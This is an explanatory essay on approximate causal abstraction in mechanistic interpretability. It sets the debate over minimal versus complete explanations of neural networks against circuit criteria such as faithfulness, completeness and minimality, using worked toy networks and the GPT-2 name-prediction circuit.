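# Approximate causal abstraction and the dispute between minimal and complete explanations of neural networks

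## Two ways to explain what a network does

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of small arithmetic steps. Training on examples, not a programmer, sets the numbers used in those steps, called weights. Its developers can therefore look up every weight and still not know how the network does its task. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, language models learn their own strategies during training, and their developers cannot read those strategies directly. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such strategies and write them as algorithms a person can follow.

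Some researchers and philosophers think a good explanation of a neural network is a short algorithm that leaves out almost everything about the network, while others want an account that includes every part that matters. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a correct simplification of a more detailed system. Its graded version, approximate causal abstraction, gives a score for how close the algorithm comes to being a correct simplification.

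### Three true descriptions of an adder

In a blog post on causal abstraction, the Stanford AI Lab uses a small network that adds three numbers. It has three inputs, three neurons in the middle (L1, L2 and L3) and one output. Suppose it has the following weights, invented for illustration.

| Neuron | Weights on the three inputs | Weight to the output | Activation on [1, 3, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|
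| L1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| L2 | 1, −1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| L3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4 |

Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up the results. The number it arrives at is its activation on that input. For [1, 3, 5], L3 computes 1×1 + 1×3 + 0×5, so its activation is 4. The output does the same with the three activations: 1×5 + 0×3 + 1×4 = 9. (Most networks also apply a non-linear function at each neuron, which this one can do without.)

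At least three descriptions of this network are true. It outputs the sum of its inputs. It adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. And it has the weights in the table, which determine its activations on each input.

The description "it outputs the sum" is equally true of a pocket calculator and leaves out the steps in between. The two-step algorithm describes steps about as briefly as possible, so it can represent a minimal explanation, while the table can represent a complete one. Both terms need more precise definitions, since an explanation can be complete in its parts, its detail or the range of inputs it covers, but the contrast is clear enough to show why each side has a case.

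The case for the short description is that people want an explanation to help them understand the network. A patient reader could work out the two-step algorithm from twelve weights, but nobody can do that with the billions of weights in a large language model. Lillicrap (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, points out that the weights and elementary operations completely describe a network, yet someone who has them still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog or chooses a move in the board game Go. A fully complete description just repeats the thing that needed explaining. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines an interpretation of a circuit (a subset of a network's parts that carries out some behaviour). Under that definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

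The argument for the fuller description is that a short one can mislead readers, who can't tell from the description alone. People ask whether a network is robust, fair or safe to deploy, and the answer may depend on a part that the short description omits. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a network's internal workings. In the adder, omitting L2 is harmless because L2 has no effect on the output, even though it has an activation on every input, but readers need the table to see that. If further training changed L2's outgoing weight from 0 to 0.1, the network would start making small errors that the two-step algorithm does not predict.

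### Networks and algorithms as causal models

Researchers compare a network with an algorithm by writing both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the values of others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 when the first two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. B2 follows the same rule for the last two inputs, and the output C follows it for B1 and B2. If the inputs are 0, 0, 1 and 0, then B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0.

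An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Holding B2 at 1 on that same input changes C to 1, because B1 and B2 now agree. The last two inputs still differ, but they no longer affect B2.

A neural network already fits the definition, with its activations as the variables and its weighted sums as the rules. The two-step algorithm also fits. Its variables are the three inputs, S1 (the sum of the first two), w (a copy of the third), and S2 (the total). The network is the low-level model and the algorithm is the high-level one, and comparing them means checking whether matching interventions have matching effects.

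In most sciences this would be a thought experiment, because nobody can set the small variables of a brain, an economy or the weather at will. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stress that a network is different. Its activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so an experimenter can stop a run after any layer, print an activation, overwrite it and let the run continue. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also points out that the low-level model of a network is perfectly known and does not approximate some further system. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that only the computing power the tools need limits access. They add that, according to many authors over the decades, even this much access to a human brain would leave us far from a good explanation of thought.

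The Stanford AI Lab shows how to test the guess that L3 in the adder network plays the role of S1 in the two-step algorithm. When the algorithm runs on [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9. When it runs on [1, 3, 5], S1 is normally 4, and replacing it with 9 changes the output from 9 to 14. In the network, with the weights above, L3 is also 9 on [4, 5, 6], and moving that value into the run on [1, 3, 5] gives 5 + 9 = 14. This match is one piece of evidence for the guess, and agreement on all inputs would establish it.

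### Why correct outputs are not enough

Suppose a second network stores the first number in L1 and the sum of the second and third in L3. It also gives the right total on every input. If the experimenter moves L3's value from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5], the output is 1 + 11 = 12. Moving L1's value also gives 12, and moving both gives 15. No choice of neurons gives 14, the result we would expect if the network added the first two numbers and then the third. That explanation is therefore false for this network, which could not have been discovered just by checking its totals on ordinary inputs.

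The same problem arises in real networks. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers perfectly, then asked how it did so. It might add any two of the numbers first, or all three at once. They note that there are endless candidates, since anyone can insert useless steps into an algorithm without changing its output. They call the all-at-once candidate the trivial model, and it fits very easily because it specifies so little.

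He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured how much networks that perform equally well can differ internally. They trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. In each network, they then looked for the smallest set of units that carries the answer, meaning that copying those units' activations from another input makes the network give that input's answer more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They found similar variation in ten training runs of one language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random starting point. The runs were 91 to 99% accurate at picking the right name to complete a sentence. The answer depended on one attention head (a component that moves information between words)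 in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

A difference in the number of parts does not establish a difference in algorithm, and these counts depend on the 90% cut-off. He and colleagues also built a clearer example with a network that has feedback loops and a simple chain that has none. Their outputs match exactly at the moment of response, so no number of input-output trials can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

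Looking inside a network does not always settle the matter either. One example comes from networks that do "clock arithmetic", in which numbers wrap around after a maximum, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sums that wrap around at 59 and concluded that small changes in design led to different algorithms. Both algorithms place each number at an angle on a circle. A "Clock" network adds the two angles. A "Pizza" network averages the two points, which gives a point at half the required angle, and a later layer doubles the angle. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

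Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the same two trained networks. They grouped all neurons that respond at the same frequency and found that the groups form nearly the same disc-shaped pattern in both networks. They concluded that the two designs share one algorithm, and that the Clock version is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. This is partly a correction of fact and partly a matter of grain, meaning how finely a description divides the network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that both kinds of network share one abstract algorithm, although their neurons differ at the low level. Whether two networks "do the same thing" can depend on how much of that difference the description includes.

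The Pizza account also didn't explain how the later layer doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues only confirmed that it does, by running every possible input through it. That might have satisfied someone in 2023 who wanted to know which algorithm the network follows, but not someone who wanted to know how each part works. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) takes up the missing step.

All this matters more because networks with the right outputs can fail in new conditions. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a language model trained on addition whose accuracy collapses when the numbers have more digits, even after its internal encoding of numbers improves. Longer numbers are also harder to represent, so the model's procedure is not the only cause. Networks with the same outputs can also respond differently to weight changes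 and further training. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from a website where people bred images by selection and one from ordinary training. Changing a single weight in the bred network can smoothly open the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the other mostly distort the image. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained networks of both kinds on only part of the picture. The bred kind forgot the rest substantially less, provided the new material suited the way it was organised. These are toy cases, but they show differences that someone who saw only the outputs would miss.

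### From a yes-or-no test to a score

Strict causal abstraction fails if even one intervention on the network has a different effect from the matching intervention on the algorithm. Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm that closely, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a graded version, which uses a single number to summarise how far the effects of matched interventions differ. The most common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, roughly the share of transplants like the one above after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A network can get every ordinary input right and still score below 100% on this measure. If the score exceeds a chosen cut-off, the algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction of the network.

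Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a case that shows why that cut-off matters. A network behaves like their comparison circuit except on one pair of different inputs, which it wrongly treats as equal. The plain circuit therefore describes the network slightly inaccurately. A second circuit with the exception written into it is exact, and by the strict definition it is the one the network implements. Yet the plain circuit is simpler and may better predict behaviour on new inputs. It also lets us call the odd case a mistake, whereas in the second circuit the wrong answer is part of the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard link this to the old problem in the philosophy of science of when an approximation can explain better than a more accurate account.

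A graded score measures how much accuracy the plain circuit gives up. It is less clear whether the score can be used to decide if that loss is worth it, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) finds that there is still no unified method for evaluating high-level explanations across disciplines. A score might end the dispute between minimal and complete explanations, or people might just disagree about how high the score should be instead of how much detail to include.

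## Deciding what a complete or minimal explanation must contain

People have to decide what an explanation should contain before they can score it. A "complete" explanation can mean one that includes every part of the network that contributes to a behaviour, one that gives all the relevant detail about how those parts work, or one that covers the whole range of the behaviour, including behaviour on unusual inputs and after changes made inside the network. A "minimal" explanation can mean one that includes as few parts as possible or one that gives as little detail about them as possible.

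Even for the adder, an explanation can satisfy one of these without satisfying the others. "L1 and L3 feed the output" names every part that matters but gives almost no detail. A list of L3's weights gives full detail about that part but omits L1. The two-step algorithm covers every input, but it stops being accurate if someone changes L2's outgoing weight. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein attributes some philosophical disputes about mechanisms partly to people confusing questions about mechanisms, representations of mechanisms and explanations. Something similar happens with neural networks when one person asks for more parts and another replies that more detail would not help.

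### How much detail mechanists ask for

Most of the philosophical work on how much detail an explanation needs comes from a debate about biology and neuroscience. Mechanists hold that explaining something means describing the entities and activities that produce it and how they are organised, such as the channels that open one after another when a neuron fires. Bradley's *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* lists several mechanists who treat completeness and specificity as virtues. One of them, Darden, warned in 2007 that filler terms can make a description with gaps look finished.

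Critics concluded that mechanists must think more detail is always better. That view would be hard to reconcile with scientific practice, since working scientists leave out nearly everything. It would also be self-defeating for complicated systems. Miłkowski (2016) argues in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* that a brain model with no simplifications may be as complex as what it is meant to explain, a problem known as Bonini's paradox.

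Craver, a leading mechanist, denies holding the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he replies that an ideally complete explanation will often be very unwieldy, and that people leave details out for legitimate practical reasons. His reply still implies that the fullest description is the ideal and that people shorten it only for the reader's convenience.

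Craver and Kaplan gave a better answer in 2020. They ask for all the detail relevant to a stated contrast. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, illustrate this with a neuron's electrical pulse. The question "why does this neuron fire?" is too vague to have a complete answer, but "why does its pulse peak at 30 millivolts rather than higher?" can have one. That answer will omit much of what the neuron needs in order to fire at all.

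Kohár and Krickel (2021) agreed about contrasts but thought Craver and Kaplan had put them in the wrong place. Craver and Kaplan still held that the mechanism itself, out in the world, does the explaining. But "30 rather than higher" is a way of describing the neuron, and nothing inside the neuron corresponds to the "rather than". Kohár and Krickel also worried that mechanisms would multiply if every contrast needed its own. Their repair is to treat the explanation as a description, and they give a procedure for finding the right one. As Krickel and colleagues summarise it for the neuron:

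1. Find the mechanism behind the actual peak of 30 millivolts.
2. Find the mechanisms that would produce higher peaks.
3. Among these, pick the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between those two that all the mechanisms in step 2 share.

Nobody could carry out step 2 in full, and Krickel and colleagues call the procedure an ideal to aim at, but it shows how a complete explanation can be abstract. Raising the adder's first input by 2 raises its output by 2. To explain why the output doesn't rise by 4, we can compare the adder with the many similar networks in which it would. In one of them, L2's outgoing weight is 1 instead of 0, and in another, L3's weight on the first input is 2 instead of 1. In all of these networks, the routes from the first input to the output add up to 2, whereas in the adder they add up to 1. This difference is the complete explanation,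 and we can state it without specifying any individual weight.

The procedure also needs a rule for how far down to go, from cells to molecules to atoms. Kohár and Krickel stop at the points where an intervention produces the phenomenon most economically. Krickel and colleagues accept that this may depend on practical matters, such as which tools an experimenter has. In a neural network, every activation is about equally easy to overwrite, so "most economical" would presumably mean overwriting the fewest numbers, which already favours a short explanation.

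Boone and Piccinini reach a similar view by a different argument in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016). Scientists usually want to explain something general, such as how neurons of some type fire, so even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation has to leave out whatever varies from one case to the next.

Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, points out that the standard accounts require a complete explanation to include all the relevant features but do not specify how to demonstrate that they are all there. He suggests building a mathematical model from only the listed components, with the properties the explanation gives them, and seeing whether it could produce the phenomenon. Researchers do much the same when they run a circuit without the rest of the network. This is a good test of whether the listed parts are enough, but an explanation can pass it and still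 omit a part that does the same job as a listed one.

### Reasons to leave detail out

Other philosophers think a shorter explanation can be better in itself, not just easier to read. In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at red cards pecks at a scarlet one. "Because the card was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at any red card. "Because it was coloured" would be too broad, since the pigeon ignores blue cards. Philosophers call this fit between cause and effect proportionality.

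Woodward, whose theory of causation is built on interventions, uses proportionality to argue that higher-level causal claims sometimes explain better than lower-level ones. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, replies that the answer depends on the choice of variables. If the variable for the card has only two values, scarlet and blue, switching between them turns the pecking on and off, so "scarlet" fits the effect perfectly. If any variable is allowed, the best fit may be something like "the pigeon encountered whatever makes it peck", which is useless. The trivial model of an adding network is unhelpful for much the same reason.

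Strevens starts with a true causal account that entails the event, then removes each piece or makes it less specific for as long as the account still entails the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. To explain why the adder's output on [1, 3, 5] is more than 5, one can drop L2 and replace the exact activations of L1 and L3 with the statement that they add up to more than 5. Explaining why the output is exactly 9 requires more detail. As with Craver and Kaplan, the amount of detail depends on what needs explaining. Strevens also noticed that people call an explanation deep for two opposite reasons, either because it gets close to the physics or because it is strikingly general. He calls the search for the right level the Goldilocks problem.

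Batterman and Rice, in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), defend a more radical kind of brevity. In one of their examples, a toy model of particles that hop around a grid and collide reproduces the flow of real fluids, although it has little in common with real molecules. They argue that the model explains the flow because physicists can show that most differences between fluids do not affect the flow, which puts the model and the real fluid in the same class. A short algorithm might similarly explain why all thirty of the odd-or-even networks trained by He and colleagues succeed, however many units carry the answer in each, but someone would first have to show why the number of units does not matter. Causal abstraction instead requires the algorithm's variables to match parts of the particular network.

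Bradley thinks more information is always better. He denies that omitting detail is a virtue, but thinks it sometimes adds information. He separates an explanation into a base, which states what happened, and a link, which is an if-then statement leading to the result. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed. The link "If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is less detailed than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", but more informative because it covers everyone. For the base, the more detailed "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed". The most informative explanation therefore combines a specific base with a general link: Bob coughed, and anyone's coughing annoys the conductor.

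The same thing happens in the adder. "If the inputs are [1, 3, 5], L3 is 4" applies to only one input, while "If the first two inputs add up to 4, L3 is 4" also applies to [2, 2, 7] and infinitely many others. I think this best explains why a short algorithm can be worth more than the table of activations it summarises.

Bradley also warns about terms that describe a thing only by its effects. If "poison" just means whatever harms an organism, then "poison causes death" is less informative than "cyanide causes death". Likewise, "L3 holds whatever the output needs" would be short but nearly uninformative. He also grants that informativeness is no reason to believe a hypothesis, so a general link still needs testing.

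The problem with Bradley's view is that, for a large language model, the most informative base would include billions of activations, which nobody could read. Kinney (2018), in *Getting the details just right*, argues instead that the right amount of detail depends partly on the context and on what the audience cares about. Explanations of different lengths could then both be good, one for an engineer repairing the adder and the other for a user checking its sums.

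### The missing rule for choosing parts

All these positions assume that somebody has already divided the system into sensible parts. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, complains that mechanists have no rule for doing so. She compares the textbook explanation of how a neuron passes on a signal with three bad ones, all of which describe organised parts that change in regular ways:

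- One replaces a real cause with a side effect, such as a slight vibration of the cell membrane that always accompanies the signal.
- Another divides the neuron into four large chunks and reports that each changes the state of the next.
- The last describes every atom.

Mechanists would reject all three. They say that an explanation should cite real causes, divide the system into its natural parts and describe it at the right level. Franklin-Hall argues that these requirements name what a good explanation gets right but can't be used to work out which parts or which level to choose.

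Interventions deal with the side effect, at least in a neural network, because overwriting it changes nothing downstream. They are less help with the other two. A researcher can intervene on a quarter of a network or on a single number, and the effects will be real in both cases. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) lets the user choose how finely to divide the network. Its parts are neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits, and filters (groups of weights that scan an image for a pattern) in three other image networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan chose these parts to balance the difficulty of the search against how easily a person could interpret the result. The choice is reasonable, but it is a practical one, and the meaning of "the smallest circuit" depends on it.

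### Three criteria for circuits

Researchers who study circuits have turned some of these demands into formulas. The best-known come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence with the right name. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit described in the paper has 26 attention heads, which find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other.

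Running the circuit alone means knocking out the other heads by replacing their activations with averages. The averages come from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so they preserve the grammar but remove the information about who is who. The measure of success, F, is the average gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong names. For the whole network, F is 3.56.

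Write M for the whole network, C for the circuit and K for a set of parts to knock out. C ∖ K is what remains of the circuit without K. The three criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit alone does about as well as the network.
- **Completeness:** for every set K of parts in the circuit, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small. The circuit and the network still do about equally well after losing the same parts. This difference is the incompleteness score.
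- **Minimality:** for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of the circuit's other parts for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large. Each part makes a difference in at least one situation.

Wang and colleagues use a network with two identical chains of parts, C1 and C2, to explain why faithfulness is not enough. Each chain can do the task alone but fails if it loses any part. An OR operation joins them, so the network succeeds if either chain does. F is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

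C1 alone is perfectly faithful, because F(M) and F(C1) are both 1. Knocking out C1 in both the circuit and the network leaves the circuit empty, so it scores 0, while the network still has C2 and scores 1. The incompleteness score is |0 − 1| = 1, the highest possible.

The minimality test keeps both chains. Removing any part v of C1 on its own has no effect, because C2 still does the task. But the test keeps v if removing it matters after some set K has been removed, and K = C2 is such a set. With C2 gone, removing v lowers the score from 1 to 0. The same argument applies to the parts of C2. A search for the smallest faithful circuit gives a different result, as the table shows. The table's last row adds an idle part that never affects the output.

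| Candidate circuit | Faithfulness gap | Highest incompleteness score | Passes the minimality test? | Smallest faithful circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes, tied with C2 |
| C1 and C2 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| C1, C2 and the idle part | 0 | 0 | No | No |

GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, F fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers named these heads Backup Name Movers and added eight of them to the circuit.

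The finished circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the network's score. Every part passes the minimality test, though some account for only about 1% of the score. Completeness is harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness scores. But a search that built K one part at a time to maximize the incompleteness score found sets that reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's score, so the circuit is incomplete by the paper's own strictest test.

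They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, which they call comparable to the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit. Knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete.

Whether backup heads belong in the explanation is debatable. In the OR network, both chains do the task on every input, whereas the backup heads do not normally move the right name to the output. Four of the eight do, however, behave much like the heads they replace. Craver and Kaplan's contrasts help decide whether to include them. An explanation of why the network answers "Mary" rather than "John" can arguably leave the backups out, but an explanation of why it still answers "Mary" after losing its main heads must include them.

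### Four ways for a circuit to be minimal

"Minimal" is no clearer than "complete", even when it refers only to parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict versions of minimality, all of which depend on a prior rule for which circuits count as faithful.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and x2 ⊕ x2. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. The network combines the six results with the same operation. Anything combined with itself gives 0, so the two copies of x1 cancel, as do the two copies of x1 ⊕ x2, and the sixth part is always 0. The network therefore outputs x2, and a circuit counts as faithful only if it also outputs x2 on every input.

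| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | All six parts: removing the first breaks it, removing the sixth does not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

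Hadad and colleagues use the first five parts to illustrate quasi-minimality, but that circuit is also locally minimal. The circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 shows the weakness of checking one part at a time. Removing either copy of x1 breaks it, but removing both leaves part 1, which is faithful. The circuit made of parts 2 and 4 has no parts that can be removed without breaking it, but it shares none with the smallest circuit. Two researchers could therefore each find a subset-minimal circuit in the same network and have no parts in common.

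The stricter versions also take more work to find. In a network with 1,000 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of ten faithfulness checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take up to about a million. A single pass that removes each part the circuit doesn't need to remain faithful will find a subset-minimal circuit, provided that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity and prove that it holds under certain strict definitions of faithfulness.

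A faithful circuit does not always stay faithful when parts are added to it. In their own example, part 1 is faithful, but parts 1 and 2 together are not. Wang and colleagues' results suggest the same for GPT-2 small. With a maximum acceptable faithfulness gap of 0.2, the simpler circuit would pass, but the larger circuit that contains it would fail.

To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for "blocking sets", groups of parts whose removal breaks every possible circuit. A faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. Under monotonicity, the smallest collection of parts that meets this requirement is the smallest faithful circuit. In the OR network, any part of C1 together with any part of C2 forms a blocking set. The smallest collection that includes a part from every such pair is one whole chain, so the method discards the other.

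### Which demands conflict

The clearest conflict is between including every part that contributes and finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the output. With C1 and C2 both present, no single removal breaks the OR network, so the pair is not even quasi-minimal. The conflict disappears if a circuit counts as faithful only when it also matches the network after every knockout in Wang and colleagues' completeness test. C1 alone then fails, and the smallest circuit that passes contains C1 and C2 but not the idle part.

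Even that test can miss active parts. In the six-part network, removing a part always has the same effect on a circuit's output as on the whole network's output. Part 1 alone therefore passes the completeness test if one compares outputs input by input, even though four of the other parts are active and cancel each other out. People will disagree about whether those four parts matter, because their effects cancel but damage to one of them would change the network's output. This has to be decided before anyone can test whether an explanation includes "every part that matters".

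An explanation can include every part of a network and still give little detail about them. Causal abstraction allows many parts of a network to stand for one variable of the algorithm, so C1 and C2 could together stand for a single variable called "answer". The alignment would then include every part, and the algorithm would still be short. However, the algorithm could not describe a change to one chain alone, because it has only one variable for both.

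Few of the philosophers here demand either all possible detail or as little as possible. Craver and Kaplan want an explanation to include everything relevant to a contrast, and Strevens wants it to leave out anything that makes no difference to the event. One explanation can satisfy all three if they agree on what needs explaining. Their remaining disagreement with Bradley is mostly about the base. He wants it to include the specifics of what happened, even if other specifics would have led to the same result.

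An explanation that covers a wider range of behaviour usually needs more parts, though sometimes only a few more. Hadad and colleagues compared circuits checked on sampled inputs with circuits proved faithful throughout a small region around those inputs. For handwritten digits, the sampled circuits averaged 12.6 neurons, and only 19% of them stayed faithful throughout the region. The proved circuits averaged 15.8 neurons. Finding each proved circuit took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for each sampled one, even though the networks were small.

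Inputs that differ more from those used to find a circuit can require new explanations as well as extra parts. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design sentences that might cause errors in GPT-2 small, in which both names appear twice. In one of them, John and Mary go to a shop, Mary has a good day, and John then gives some milk to someone, whose name the network must predict. The network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. Some of the heads that normally respond to the repetition of "John" also responded to the repetition of "Mary", whereas the sentences used to find the circuit repeat only one name. Wang and colleagues write that they do not fully understand what the network does in these cases.

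## Measuring how well an algorithm matches a network

Once researchers have decided what an explanation should contain, they can measure how well a proposed algorithm matches the network. They do this in four steps:

1. They write the algorithm as a causal model.
2. They align it with the network by stating which activations stand for which variable.
3. They run matched interchange interventions. Each one runs both models on one input, the base, while fixing a variable at the value it takes on another input, the source.
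4. They count how often the two models give the same output.

The transplant from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] in the adder was an interchange intervention. An experimenter could set L3 to any number. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers often prefer transplants because a transplanted value, unlike random noise or an arbitrary constant, is one the network really produces on some input.

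### Aligning variables with parts of the network

An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of activations and a map from their values to the variable's values. The groups cannot overlap, and some activations may belong to no group. In the adder, L3 stands for S1, L1 stands for w, the network's output stands for S2, and L2 belongs to no group. The maps here are trivial. For example, L3 is 4 exactly when S1 is 4.

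People choose how to encode a network's inputs and read its outputs, so they already know those maps. For the variables in between, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues run the network and the algorithm on the same input and pair the network's activations with the variable's value. This fails when the same activation is paired with two different values. In the second adder, L3 holds the sum of the last two numbers, so it is 8 on both [1, 3, 5] and [4, 3, 5], but S1 is 4 on the first input and 7 on the second. L3 therefore cannot stand for S1 in that network.

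Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and have a separate set of activations for each one. This complicates alignment because the token that matters may come later in a long question than in a short one. Mueller and colleagues therefore let an alignment specify the position with a rule, such as "the token of the correct choice".

### Exact causal abstraction

An algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of a network if it makes no difference whether we intervene first and then translate, or translate first and then intervene. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this as:

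τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the final values of all a model's variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. After the transplant in the adder, L3 = 9, L1 = 5 and the output is 14. τ translates these into S1 = 9, w = 5 and S2 = 14. Setting S1 to 9 in the algorithm gives the same three values. The equation must hold for every intervention that the alignment can translate.

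Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any alignment amounts to three operations on the network:

- **Marginalization** drops some variables and connects their causes directly to their effects.
- **Variable merge** combines several variables into one.
- **Value merge** treats several values of a variable as the same value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate exact abstraction with a network of thirteen variables. The network computes whether two pairs have the same relation, meaning that both contain equal items or both contain unequal items. The algorithm is their comparison circuit, in which B1 and B2 are each 1 if the items in the corresponding pair are equal, and C is 1 if B1 and B2 have the same value.

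The network has four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1. It has two layers of four neurons and one output, Y. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first layer computes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The sum h1 + h2 is therefore 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is unequal. Call this sum d1, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair d2. The second layer computes:

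- k1 = ReLU(d1 − d2) and k2 = ReLU(d2 − d1)
- k3 = d1 and k4 = d2

The output layer adds k1 and k2 to weighted copies of k3 and k4, then applies ReLU again. An output of 0 means "same relation", and anything above 0 means "different relation".

The published weight matrix gives k3 and k4 a weight of 0.99 each, but these weights appear to need minus signs. The table shows the output with and without the minus signs.

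| First pair | Second pair | k1, k2, k3, k4 | Y with 0.99, as printed | Y with −0.99 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| Equal | Unequal | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1.99 | 0.01 | Different |
| Unequal | Equal | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.99 | 0.01 | Different |
| Unequal | Unequal | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.98 | 0 | Same |

The network with the printed weights gives the wrong answer whenever both pairs are unequal, as on the input 1, 0, 1, 0. With minus signs, it is right on all sixteen inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also use minus signs in their formula for a similar network, with a weight of −(1 − ε) for some small number ε. A weight of exactly −1 would make the output 0 even when only one pair is unequal.

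The corrected network becomes the comparison circuit in three steps. Marginalization drops k1 through k4, so that Y depends directly on the first layer. Variable merge combines h1 and h2 into B1, and h3 and h4 into B2. B1 then has three possible values: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Value merge turns (0, 0) into 1, for "equal", and the other two into 0, for "unequal". It does the same for B2. It also turns an output of 0 into C = 1 and an output of 0.01 into C = 0.

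One example intervention uses 1, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 0, 0, 1, 0 as the source. On the base, only the first pair is unequal, so both models return "different". The intervention sets B2 to its value from the source, which is 0. B1 is also 0, so the algorithm's answer changes to "same". In the network, h3 and h4 take the values 1 and 0 from the source, Y falls from 0.01 to 0, and the answer also changes to "same".

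The equation covers only interventions that the alignment can translate, and even this small network allows others. Suppose someone sets h3 and h4 to 5, which no input does, while the first pair is equal. Since h3 equals h4, the natural reading is that B2 is 1, and the algorithm would output "same". But Y is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so the network outputs "different". The alignment therefore has to leave such values untranslated, and exact abstraction does not constrain what the network does when someone sets them.

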